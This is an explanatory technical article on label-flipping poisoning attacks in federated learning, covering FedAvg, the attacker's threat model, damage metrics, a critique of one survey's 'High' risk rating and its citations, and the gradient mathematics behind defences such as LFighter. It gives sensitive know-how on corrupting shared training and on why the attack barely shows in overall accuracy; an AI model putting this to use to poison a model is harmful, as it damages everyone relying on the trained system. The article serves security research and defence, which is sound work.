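# Label reversal (label-flipping) poisoning in federated learning: how it works and why it is rated high risk

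## What label flipping in federated learning is

Label flipping is an attack on the training of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as images or messages into classes. The attacker relabels training examples of one class as another without changing the inputs. A classifier trained on this data tends to mistake the first class for the second. In federated learning, many parties train one model together without sharing their data, so no one at the centre can check the labels. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the attack under the less common name "label reversal" and rates its risk "High".

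### One round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for a way of training models on phones. Photographs and typed messages make good training data but are private, so the method leaves the data on the phone and sends the model there instead. Each participating device or organisation is a client, and a central server coordinates the clients. The model they share is the global model. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, form a long vector $w$.

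Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server samples some of the eligible clients. A phone might be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The sampled clients download the current parameters $w_t$ and a training program.
3. Each of them trains the model on its own examples.
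4. The server collects the results, and may drop clients that are too slow to report.
5. The server combines the results into new parameters $w_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

In step 3 a client usually runs stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch $b$ of its examples and computes the loss $\ell$, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

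$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The client repeats this for every batch and may go through its data several times. Labels enter federated training here and nowhere else, and the client supplies them.

For step 5 the server needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many trained copies into one model. McMahan and colleagues proposed Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which is still the standard:

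$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients sampled in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the vector that client $k$ obtained by local training, and $n_k$ is its number of examples. A client with twice the data counts twice. It is often handier to work with a client's update, the change $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ that local training made. Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule reads

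$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

In one of the set-ups that McMahan and colleagues tested, 100 clients held 600 images each and ten of them trained in each round, so every update had a weight of one tenth. The averaging formula does not depend on whether a client's labels are true, so a client that trained on false labels would still have contributed a tenth of that round's average.

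### Phones, institutions and uneven data

Federated systems come in two main types. In cross-device systems, the clients are phones or other small devices, as in Google's Gboard keyboard. In cross-silo systems, they are organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Cross-device systems can have up to millions of clients, while cross-silo systems usually have no more than a hundred (Huang, Huang and Liu, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, 2022). *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives two organisations as the minimum for a cross-silo system.

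A malicious client's influence depends on how many clients train in each round and how often it takes part. Avent and colleagues' order-of-magnitude figures for a typical cross-device application, last revised in 2021, are 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds per model, with any one device likely to take part only once. A malicious phone among 1,000 sampled phones with equal data therefore has a weight of one thousandth in a single round, while a malicious hospital among ten hospitals with equal data has a weight of one tenth in every round. As Avent and colleagues observe, one malicious client may be insignificant in the first case and have an enormous effect in the second.

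Systems also differ in how data is distributed across clients. If every client's examples come from the same distribution, the data is IID (independent and identically distributed); otherwise it is non-IID. McMahan and colleagues built both versions from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. For the IID version, they shuffled the 60,000 training images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each client two blocks, so most clients held only two digits. Each digit filled about 20 blocks, so only about a fifth of the clients held any 1s. An attacker who wanted to relabel 1s would need to control at least one of those clients.

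Real data are almost never IID, and uneven class counts are only one reason. Avent and colleagues list others, including that the same input can correctly have different labels on different clients because people differ in taste or come from different regions. For example, two honest users may attach opposite sentiments to the same sentence. Such disagreement can look like an attack to a server that receives only updates.

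### The attack itself

Suppose client $i$ holds a dataset $D_i$ of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its label. The attacker picks a source class $s$ and a target class $t$. Every malicious client, meaning every client the attacker controls, replaces its dataset with

$$D_i' = \{(x, \varphi(y)) : (x,y) \in D_i\}, \qquad \varphi(s) = t, \quad \varphi(y) = y \ \text{for all other labels.}$$

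Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues define the attack this way in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) and write it as source → target. After flipping the labels, the malicious client still trains with the loss function, optimiser and settings that the server prescribed, as Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues explain in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022). It then sends the resulting update to the server.

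*Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) uses the standard example of relabelling handwritten 1s as 7s. If a malicious client holds 600 images drawn evenly from all ten digits, about 60 of them show a 1, and the attacker relabels all of these as 7. The client then has about 120 images labelled 7, half of them wrongly, and none labelled 1. It still has 600 examples, so its weight in FedAvg does not change. If the attack succeeds, the final model classifies new 1s as 7s.

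The attacker needs control over the training data on its own clients. Tolpegin and colleagues name three ways to get it: adding devices to the system, compromising honest participants' devices, or bribing participants. In some applications, the attacker may not have to edit any files. McMahan and colleagues point out that labels on phones often come from ordinary use, such as which photos a person deletes or shares, so someone who deliberately misuses the app produces false labels.

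The attacker does not need to know the model's architecture or loss function, or how the classes are distributed over the whole system. It has no access to other clients' data, and in the usual threat model the server is honest and the attacker cannot tamper with it. Like every sampled client, the attacker receives the current model, but it does not use the model to flip labels. It relabels its data once, before training, which takes almost no computation and leaves the client's federated-learning software unchanged. To work together, several malicious clients only have to agree on two labels.

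The attacker controls training labels on some clients. Those clients' updates are averaged into the global model, so the wrong prediction appears wherever anyone uses that model, including on honest clients and on devices that never took part in training. Some descriptions of the attack are misleading on this point. Liang and colleagues summarise its purpose as "to control clients to predict a sample with a pre-defined label", which suggests that the attacker takes over the clients that make the wrong predictions. The harm may also come late. In the cross-device systems that Avent and colleagues describe, the models sent out during training make no predictions for users, and the finished model goes through quality checks, a live comparison with its predecessor on some devices, and a staged release. A model that reads 1s as 7s has to get past those checks before it does any damage.

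### Its place among poisoning attacks

Poisoning attacks corrupt training. Researchers divide them by method into data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training examples and then trains normally, and model poisoning, where the attacker alters the update itself before sending it. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning. Lyu and colleagues class it more narrowly as dirty-label poisoning, in contrast to clean-label attacks, where the attacker can't change the labels because some process certifies them.

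Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because any corruption of the data ends up as some change in the update. An attacker who can send any update could therefore send the one that label flipping would have produced. It is less clear whether false data can reproduce any harmful update. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably the stronger method, though they knew of no formal result. They also saw an advantage in data poisoning, since many more clients may be able to falsify data than to tamper with updates, especially among phones. An attacker who can influence what a device records, but not the software that trains on it, is limited to data poisoning.

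By aim, researchers separate targeted from untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack tries to make the model bad at everything or to stop training from converging. A targeted attack tries to cause errors on chosen inputs or classes and leave the rest intact, partly because a model that still works well elsewhere attracts less attention. Label flipping from one class to another is targeted, and its measured effects bear this out. Tolpegin and colleagues attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the clients malicious. For each of three source and target pairs, the share of source-class images that the model got right fell by about six percentage points. In the eight classes that the attack did not involve, the combined change was at most 0.34 points. (Backdoors are targeted as well, but they act only on inputs that carry a trigger or some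 special property, while label flipping aims at a whole class.)

The two aims are harder to tell apart when there are few classes. Jebreel and colleagues also flipped labels in a set of film reviews with only two classes, positive and negative. The source class is half of all the reviews, so an attack that makes the model misclassify that whole class leaves it useless for most purposes.

### How researchers measure the damage

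Three measures recur in the experiments, all computed on test examples with true labels. Write $\hat{y}$ for the label that the global model predicts.

$$\text{source recall} = \frac{\#\{y = s,\ \hat{y} = s\}}{\#\{y = s\}} \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{y = s,\ \hat{y} = t\}}{\#\{y = s\}}$$

Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model labels correctly. Suppose the test set has 1,000 images of the digit 1, and the model labels 700 as 1, 250 as 7 and 50 as other digits. Source recall is then 70% and the attack success rate is 25%. The two need not add up to 100%, because a poisoned model can also mislabel source images as classes other than the attacker's target.

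An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the same figure for a clean model, which also makes some of the errors the attacker wants. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 model trained without any attack misclassified 200 of the 1,000 test images of dogs as cats (20%), but only 16 of the 1,000 images of airplanes as birds (1.6%).

Overall accuracy is the weakest of the three as a warning sign, for a reason that is plain arithmetic. With ten classes of equal size, accuracy is the mean of the ten class recalls:

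$$A = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{c=1}^{10} R_c$$

If the attack drives source recall from $R_s$ to zero and recall on the other nine classes does not change, accuracy falls by $R_s/10$. Since $R_s$ is at most 100%, accuracy can fall by at most ten percentage points. A digit classifier that gets 95% of every class right would drop from 95% to 85.5% if it misclassified every 1. With a hundred equal classes, the largest possible drop is one percentage point.

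In practice, overall accuracy can fall even less. When Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled dogs as cats on 40% of the clients, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified every dog in the test set, yet overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dog recall without the attack was about 69%, so losing the dogs lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The net fall was only 3.9 points because the other classes together gained about three. Much of that gain probably came from cats, since a model that labels every doubtful animal a cat also gets more of the real cats right. Cat recall rose by three points in the runs with 10% malicious clients. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen a slightly worse model and might have attributed the drop to chance.

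### Where the attack came from

Label flipping is older than federated learning. *BadLabel* (2023), a study of learning from wrong labels, traces it to work by Barreno and colleagues in 2010, who labelled legitimate emails as "spam" to get past a spam detector. In 2011 Biggio and colleagues used false labels to attack support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. In 2012 Xiao and colleagues treated the choice of labels as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the flips that maximise the classifier's loss. This early work dealt with simple models and two classes.

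Most researchers studying wrong labels at that time assumed honest mistakes, and so did the designers of some of the first defences. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes a support vector machine, also by Biggio and colleagues, that accounts for label noise by assuming that every label flips independently with the same probability. This assumption fits a careless annotator reasonably well, but not a client that relabels every 1 and leaves every 8 alone.

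Research on the problem extended to jointly trained neural networks in 2016, the year McMahan and colleagues named federated learning. Auror, a defence for collaborative deep learning, sorted participants' updates into two clusters and treated the smaller one as suspect. It relied on IID data, and Jebreel and colleagues report that such methods make many errors when the data are not IID. Fung and colleagues studied label flipping in federated learning itself in 2018, and Tolpegin and colleagues examined it experimentally in detail in 2020. Optimised flips like those Xiao and colleagues computed require a view of the training data. A federated attacker sees only the data its own clients hold, so it uses a cruder attack and flips the labels of a whole class.

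## The high risk rating and what it rests on

Liang and colleagues rate five kinds of poisoning attack in a single table. Label flipping, which they call label reversal, is one of three they rate High.

| Aim | Attack | Risk level | Description | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Backdoor | High | Embeds triggers in the model parameters that clients upload | 15 |
| Targeted | Label reversal | High | "to control clients to predict a sample with a pre-defined label" | 5 |
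| Targeted | Partial corruption | Medium | Corrupts one task of the model | 2 |
| Untargeted | Disruption | High | Makes it impossible for the model to converge | 4 |
| Untargeted | Exploitation ("utilization" in the original table) | Low | Uses the global model for secret communication | 2 |

### No stated scale

Liang and colleagues do not define High, Medium or Low. They introduce the table in one sentence, which says it presents "the classification and threat level of poisoning attacks", and then describe the attacks without returning to the grades. They write "threat" in that sentence but "risk" in the column heading. Security specialists usually distinguish a threat, which is something that could do harm, from risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. It is therefore unclear whether the grades take likelihood into account.

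A later table grades nine defences for "Capability", again without a scale, but figures in the text partly explain the grades. FLTrust still works when 60% of clients are malicious and GAA when 90% are, and both are graded High. Ensemble federated learning, graded Low, kept accuracy above 80% with up to 40 malicious clients in 1,000. The figures for attacks don't explain their ratings in the same way. Liang and colleagues mention a backdoor attack by a single malicious client, a disruption attack that needs 15% of clients, and label flipping by 10% to 40% of clients, all rated High.

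Stealth does not explain the grades either. Disruption is rated High, although Liang and colleagues write that most untargeted attacks are easy to detect from the model's accuracy. Exploitation is rated Low even though it includes covert attacks, namely free-riding, where a client pretends to train in order to obtain the model, and sending hidden messages through the model.

A shortage of defences doesn't explain the high rating any better. Liang and colleagues list ten groups of defences against targeted attacks. Six of them cover label reversal, while none covers partial corruption, which is rated lower. They also know of no specific defence against free-riding.

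The grades do fit one criterion, the damage a successful attack does to the model. Exploitation leaves the model largely useful. Partial corruption spoils one task and is, in Liang and colleagues' words, "not as strong as the backdoor attack". The other three either let the attacker control some predictions or ruin training. This is an inference from five grades, and Liang and colleagues may have used a different criterion. If it is right, "High" describes how much damage a successful attack would do but not how likely one is.

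### Reasons and reservations in the text

The closest thing to a justification for the rating is a brief remark by Liang and colleagues, who call label flipping one of the important targeted attacks "due to its simple assumption and good attack performance". The simple assumption is presumably that the attacker changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone. They give no figure for the attack's performance.

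In the same paragraph they write that "it is a strong assumption that most of the data have been hijacked". Taken literally, this does not describe the experiments they cite. Tolpegin and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 clients, so each held 1,000 images, about 100 of them of dogs. When 20 of the clients (40%) were malicious, the attack relabelled about 2,000 dog images as cats. These were 4% of the training data but 40% of the dog images, so an attacker can control a large part of one class while leaving nearly all of the data unchanged.

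Perhaps Liang and colleagues meant clients rather than examples, since they write that the remaining difficulty is to get the same effect with as few clients as possible. But they also call 10% to 40% of clients "a small number", and whether it is small depends heavily on the system. Forty percent is four clients in a network of ten hospitals and 400,000 in a network of a million phones. They add in their closing section that the number of malicious clients needed for success varies with the distribution of the data, and that nobody has explained mathematically why. A single rating for the attack therefore has to cover systems with very different sizes and data distributions.

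Their other reservation concerns data poisoning in general. Citing work by Bhagoji and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, they hold that model poisoning is the more serious threat. Label flipping can still be rated High, since two attacks can both meet the threshold while one is much worse, but the rating doesn't show how label flipping compares with model poisoning.

### The five works cited

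Of the five works cited for label reversal, only the study by Tolpegin and colleagues examines label flipping in federated learning. Two others examine it in support vector machines trained in one place, and the remaining two are about other topics.

The older of these two is the 2012 study that treated the choice of flips as an optimisation problem, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. Their attacker has a budget $C$:

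$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in T} V\big(y, f_{S'}(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i z_i \le C, \qquad z_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $z_i = 1$ means that the attacker flips label $i$, at cost $c_i$. $S'$ is the training set after the flips, $f_{S'}$ is the classifier trained on it, $V$ is the loss and $T$ is a test set. Finding the best combination of flips is impractical, so they devised ALFA, an algorithm that finds a good one.

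On many of the ten real-world datasets tested, flipping 20 of 200 training labels raised the error of one type of support vector machine to 50%, which is no better than random guessing when the two classes are equal in size. The damage depended heavily on which labels were flipped. In an example with artificial data, flipping 20 of 100 labels raised the error from 3.2% to 32.4% when ALFA chose the labels, but only to 4.0% when they were chosen at random.

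This is good evidence that false labels can severely degrade a classifier, but weak evidence for the high risk rating. The attacker sees the whole training set, which no federated client does. The attacker also tries to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind, so the attack is untargeted by Liang and colleagues' own definition, although they cite the paper in a row for targeted attacks. The second paper, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015), also covers flips chosen to maximise a support vector machine's error, so the same limits apply.

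The fourth citation, *Federated Multi-Task Learning* (Smith, Chiang and colleagues, 2017), proposes MOCHA, a method that trains a separate but related model for each device instead of one global model. MOCHA addresses communication overhead, slow devices and devices that drop out. Dropping out is a different problem from label flipping, because a device that drops out sends no update rather than one trained on false labels.

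The fifth, *Federated Learning in Distributed Medical Databases* (Silva, Gutman and colleagues, 2018), analysed brain scans of 1,310 people from four research databases without pooling the scans, looking for patterns of variation linked to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The study includes no attacker. Its main method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most and does not use class labels, so an attacker would have no labels to flip.

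The likely explanation is a referencing error. Silva and colleagues' paper appears twice in Liang and colleagues' reference list, the first time among medical applications, where it belongs. Liang and colleagues also cite Smith and colleagues' paper elsewhere as an example of ordinary federated learning. Yet these two papers are the only citations for the statement that label reversal is a successful attack in machine learning generally. The two papers on support vector machines would have supported that statement. The backdoor row has the same fault. Its last three citations are to papers on graph, one-shot and personalised federated learning, which Liang and colleagues cite elsewhere as examples of new frameworks.

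The opening citation in their text on label reversal omits the table's two stray papers and adds two others. One is the 2018 work by Fung and colleagues, who did study label flipping in federated learning. The other is about distributed backdoors, and Liang and colleagues also describe it, correctly, among backdoor attacks. Across the table and the text, the evidence on label flipping in federated learning comes from Fung and colleagues and from Tolpegin and colleagues.

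### One experiment under two grades

Both works cited for partial corruption, which is rated only Medium, are also cited for attacks rated High. Tolpegin and colleagues' study is cited for label reversal, and the other, on poisoning subgroups of the data, is cited for backdoors.

The intended difference seems to be control. A label reversal attacker decides which wrong label the model gives, while partial corruption only makes the model worse at one task, such as recognising a particular digit. Liang and colleagues remark that controlling a model is generally thought harder than corrupting it, which would explain why they grade control higher.

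Suppose two poisoned models each correctly classify 700 of 1,000 images of the digit 1. The first labels the other 300 as 7, the attacker's target. The second spreads them across the remaining digits, with only a few labelled 7. Source recall is 70% for both models, but the attack success rate is 30% for the first and close to zero for the second. Under Liang and colleagues' distinction, the first model shows label reversal and the second shows partial corruption.

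Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment fits both descriptions. The attacker tried to make the model mistake one class for another, such as dogs for cats. But Tolpegin and colleagues defined the attacker's general goal as high error on particular classes, and their main measure was source recall, which falls equally whether a dog is labelled "frog" or "cat". Source recall alone therefore establishes only partial corruption. To show that the attacker controls the label, an experiment must also report which classes the model predicted instead.

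The difference matters more in some applications than in others. An attacker who wants a spam filter to pass spam needs one particular wrong answer, while any wrong label may be enough for someone who wants a competitor's product to fail at recognising dogs.

### Terms that differ from common use

Some of Liang and colleagues' terms could mislead people who also read other work. They write that label reversal is also known as the "sibyl attack", citing Fung and colleagues. A Sybil (the usual spelling) is one of several false identities run by a single attacker. An attacker can use Sybils to control many clients, which could then flip labels, plant backdoors or carry out other attacks. An attacker could also flip labels on a few real devices without creating any false identities.

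"Dirty label attack", their other synonym, is the broader category in which Lyu and colleagues place label flipping.

Liang and colleagues call backdoors "clean label" attacks because, in their account, the attacker adds a trigger and leaves the label unchanged. Some backdoors work this way, but in others the attacker also changes the label, so the presence of a trigger doesn't determine whether an attack is clean-label. The 2017 work by Gu and colleagues, which Lyu and colleagues cite for dirty-label poisoning, uses a backdoor that changes the label.

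Researchers also disagree about the aim of label flipping. *Cronus* (2019), a study of robust collaborative learning, uses it as an untargeted attack. All the malicious participants flip labels in the same way, as they do in Tolpegin and colleagues' attack, but *Cronus* measures success by general damage. A grade for "label flipping" could therefore refer to a targeted attack in one paper and an untargeted one in another.

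### Other published classifications

Other classifications offer little to compare with the High rating. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by what the attacker tampers with and what is harmed as a result. Label flipping is its standard example of a "data to model" attack. Its table of such attacks has columns for the attacker's objective and the kind of data poisoned, but none for severity.

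They do discuss severity in words, and they describe when the attack is dangerous, which a one-word grade cannot convey. They write that a small number of malicious clients can degrade a "defenseless" system, but that honest updates can quickly erase the effect if the server stops selecting those clients. They also judge that attacks that tamper with both data and updates can be stealthier and more persistent.

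The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10 (OWASP, 2023) has a single entry for data poisoning, ML02, so any assessment of that entry covers label flipping together with every other way of corrupting training data, in federated systems and elsewhere. OWASP also maintains the AI Exchange, a larger catalogue of threats and controls. The catalogue is organised by where and how an attack takes place rather than by impact, so model theft, for instance, appears in three places.

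### What a rating has to take into account

A usable rating of label flipping has to cover at least six factors.

| Factor | What a rating should state | What Liang and colleagues give for label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | What the attacker must know and do, including the cost of gaining control of clients | A "simple assumption": the attacker changes only labels |
| Share of clients | The smallest malicious share that does a stated amount of damage, for a stated distribution of data | 10% to 40% in one study; the number varies with the data |
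| Harm | Source recall, attack success rate, and what the errors cost in use | "Good attack performance", without a figure |
| Visibility | Whether the operator would notice from overall accuracy, tests of each class, or the updates | A general remark that clients' data and local training are invisible to others |
| Persistence | How long the wrong predictions last after malicious clients stop taking part | Nothing |
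| Defences | Which defence the server runs, and how much damage gets past it | Six groups of defences that target the attack |

These factors depend on one another. Relabelling the data on one phone takes almost no effort, but gaining control of 400 phones out of 1,000 may take a great deal, so the effort depends on the share of clients the attacker must control. That share depends on the defence. If a robust aggregation rule doubles the number of malicious clients needed, the attack takes more effort, even though a large enough attacker can still succeed.

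Whether the damage lasts also depends on when the attack happens during training. If honest updates undo the damage within a few rounds, an attack that ends early may not affect the finished model, but the same attack in the last round is not corrected before the model is used. An attacker who doesn't know when training will end has to keep malicious clients in the system for longer, which again takes effort.

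An attack that is harder to see in overall accuracy also misclassifies fewer inputs. With a hundred equally common classes, losing one barely lowers overall accuracy because at most one input in a hundred is newly misclassified. How much harm this does depends on the class. Misclassifying one type of garment in a shopping app loses the operator a few sales, but misclassifying the malignant tumours in a set of scans may mean missing the only cases that mattered.

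## How a changed label changes a client's update

The server receives only updates, so a false label can affect the global model only through the gradient of the loss. In the last layer of an ordinary classifier, that gradient has a simple formula.

### From the label to the gradient

The earlier layers of a neural network turn an input into a list of numbers called features, which form a vector $h$. The last layer, or output layer, combines the features into one output per class, $z = Wh$, where row $w_c$ of the matrix $W$ holds the weights for class $c$. (Most models also add a constant to each output, the bias, which acts like the weight of a feature that always equals 1.) The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to one:

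$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label $y$:

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$. The first term adds $-1$ if $c$ is the label and nothing otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to all the outputs is therefore the error vector $p - e_y$, where the one-hot label $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Since $z = Wh$, the gradient for the last layer is

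$$\nabla_W \ell = (p - e_y)\,h^\top .$$

Both $p$ and $h$ come from the input and the current model, so the label enters only through $e_y$. For an example of the source class $s$ that the attacker relabels as the target class $t$, the flipped gradient minus the honest one is

$$(p - e_t)h^\top - (p - e_s)h^\top = (e_s - e_t)h^\top .$$

The probabilities cancel. The two gradients differ by $h$ in the source row, by $-h$ in the target row, and by nothing in any other row. Training subtracts the gradient, so one step of size $\eta$ changes the weights as follows:

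| Row of $W$ | Change with the true label $s$ | Change with the flipped label $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source, $w_s$ | $+\eta(1-p_s)h$ | $-\eta p_s h$ |
| Target, $w_t$ | $-\eta p_t h$ | $+\eta(1-p_t)h$ |
| Any other class, $w_c$ | $-\eta p_c h$ | $-\eta p_c h$ |

Training with the true label raises the source output for this input and lowers the target output. Flipping the label reverses both changes, even though the training code is the same.

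### A worked example

If a three-class model gives an input of class 1 the probabilities $p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$, the honest error vector is $(-0.10, 0.08, 0.02)$, with length about 0.13. If the attacker relabels the input as class 2, the error vector becomes $(0.90, -0.92, 0.02)$, with length about 1.29. The flipped example therefore produces a gradient about ten times as large, in nearly the opposite direction (about 168 degrees from the honest one).

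Suppose $h$ has length 1 and the step size is 0.1. An honest step raises the output for class 1 by 0.010 and lowers the output for class 2 by 0.008. The flipped step lowers the output for class 1 by 0.090 and raises the output for class 2 by 0.092.

A false label changes a well-trained model's update more than a correct label does. The model already predicts the correct label with high confidence, so it has little left to learn from that label, but a false label contradicts its prediction almost completely.

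| Model's probabilities | Honest error | Flipped error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |
| (0.60, 0.32, 0.08) | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.13 | 1.29 | 10 |
| (0.99, 0.008, 0.002) | 0.013 | 1.40 | 108 |

At the start of training, an example affects the model equally strongly whether its label is correct or flipped. As training continues, correctly labeled examples of the source class have less effect on each step, while each flipped example has more.

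### The limit on a single false label

The flipped error in the table approaches $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and can't exceed it. For any label $y$,

$$\lVert p - e_y\rVert^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{c \neq y} p_c^2 \;\le\; 2(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; 2,$$

because the probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-p_y$, and the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. The last-layer gradient of one example is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $h$, whatever its label. The difference that a flip makes, $(e_s - e_t)h^\top$, is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert h\rVert$ long.

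The effect on a client's average gradient shrinks with the share of its examples that are flipped. If a tenth of a client's images belong to the source class, relabelling them all shifts the client's average last-layer gradient by at most $0.14$ times the length of its longest feature vector. A client that tampers with its update directly has no such limit, because it can multiply the update by any number.

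Once the model is confident, the attacker gains little by choosing a different target class. In the worked example, relabelling the input as class 3, the least likely class, gives an error of length 1.33 instead of 1.29.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a looser version of the bound, with 2 in place of $\sqrt{2}$, for softmax regression, a model with no earlier layers, where $h$ is the input itself. It then uses the resulting limit to prove convergence theorems for plain averaging. Peng, Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of them malicious, and measured how far the malicious client's gradient lay from the average honest gradient. The distance stayed bounded, but any finite experiment would give a finite distance, so the comparison with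 honest clients is more informative. When each honest client held only one class, the honest gradient furthest from the average was about as far away as the malicious one.

The bound limits each step, but a small push can still do damage if it points the same way in every round.

### When honest and flipped gradients meet

Suppose all clients hold similar images of the source class, and a share $q$ of these images carries the flipped label. For one such input, the average error vector is

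$$p - (1-q)\,e_s - q\,e_t ,$$

which is zero when $p_s = 1-q$ and $p_t = q$. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the opposing gradients balance when the model gives the source class 90% and the target class 10%. It still predicts the source class.

For ambiguous inputs, however, the changed labels can change the prediction. Suppose that blurry photographs of a certain kind show a dog 55% of the time and a cat 45% of the time. If the attacker relabels a tenth of the dogs as cats, only 49.5% of these photographs are labeled "dog", so the best prediction for them becomes "cat". In general, the prediction changes for inputs whose true chance of belonging to the source class is between $0.5$ and $0.5/(1-q)$. The upper limit is about 56% when $q$ is 10%, so the prediction changes only for inputs that were already almost evenly split between the two classes. This fits the modest loss of source recall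 that Tolpegin and colleagues measured with 10% malicious clients.

This calculation understates the damage when a larger share of labels is flipped. At 40%, it predicts that the model still recognises any dog it would otherwise have rated more than 83% likely to be a dog, but in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment the model misclassified every dog in the test set. FedAvg averages the results of many local steps instead of single gradients, so it only approximates training on everyone's pooled data.

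At the balance point, both honest and malicious clients still have errors on source-class examples. When $q$ is 10%, the error on each example has length 0.14 for honest clients and 1.27 for malicious ones. On the other classes, all clients train towards the same labels, so their errors shrink together. Jebreel and colleagues therefore predicted that the gradients in the source and target rows would stay large throughout training while the others shrank.

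The prediction held in experiments on MNIST, with 100 clients and 7s relabelled as 1s, and on CIFAR-10, with dogs relabelled as cats and 20 clients whose class proportions varied moderately. The gradients in the source and target rows remained larger than those in the other rows with both 10% and 30% of clients malicious.

### One client trained twice

A second experiment by Jebreel and colleagues isolates the effect on a single client. They used ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 20 clients, giving each 2,500 images. They trained one client on its true labels, then relabelled its cat images as dogs and trained it again. Local training ran for three epochs, or passes over the data, in batches of 32. The "gradient" they measured is the client's total parameter change over the round, reversed in sign and divided by the step size.

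| Part of the update | Size, true labels | Size, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Source and target rows | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other rows of the output layer | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The two updates are nearly identical as whole vectors, but in the source and target rows the flipped update is 2.8 times as large and points in a substantially different direction. These differences are smaller than in the worked example, where the ratio was tenfold and the angle was 168 degrees, because images of all ten classes contribute to these two rows and the client flipped only the cat labels.

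The published sizes aren't quite consistent. If the last two lines of the table make up the whole output layer, the squares of their sizes should add up to the square of the layer's size. That would make the layer's sizes about 60 and 92, but the table gives 72.94 and 100.23. The gap is too small to affect the main result. A more serious limitation is that Jebreel and colleagues report no second honest run, so the table doesn't show how much two updates from the same client differ by chance, for instance because the batches came in a different order. The theory predicts the change they found in the source and target rows, but a baseline would help in interpreting the rest of the update.

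LFighter, the defence that Jebreel and colleagues built on this analysis, looks only at the rows of the suspected source and target classes.

### What changes in the earlier layers

The earlier layers learn from the derivative of the loss with respect to the features,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = W^\top (p - e_y) = \sum_c p_c w_c - w_y .$$

Flipping the label from the source class to the target class changes the gradient passed back to the earlier layers by $w_s - w_t$, where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the two classes' rows in the final layer's weight matrix. Training then adjusts the earlier layers so that the input's features match the target row better, instead of the source row. The size of this change depends on how different the two rows are, so the fixed factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in the final layer doesn't carry over to the earlier layers.

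From there, the error passes back layer by layer, and each layer mixes it with the errors of all the classes. This makes the attack hard to see in the early layers. Jebreel and colleagues add that these layers usually extract features that serve every class, and that most parameters in a large network are redundant.

The honest and flipped updates are vectors with a length of about 351,000, so the angle of 0.41 degrees between them corresponds to a difference of about 2,500. The same calculation for the output layer gives about 100. Most of the difference therefore lies in the earlier layers, although an unknown part of it may be chance. It is hard to notice because the rest of the update is so much larger.

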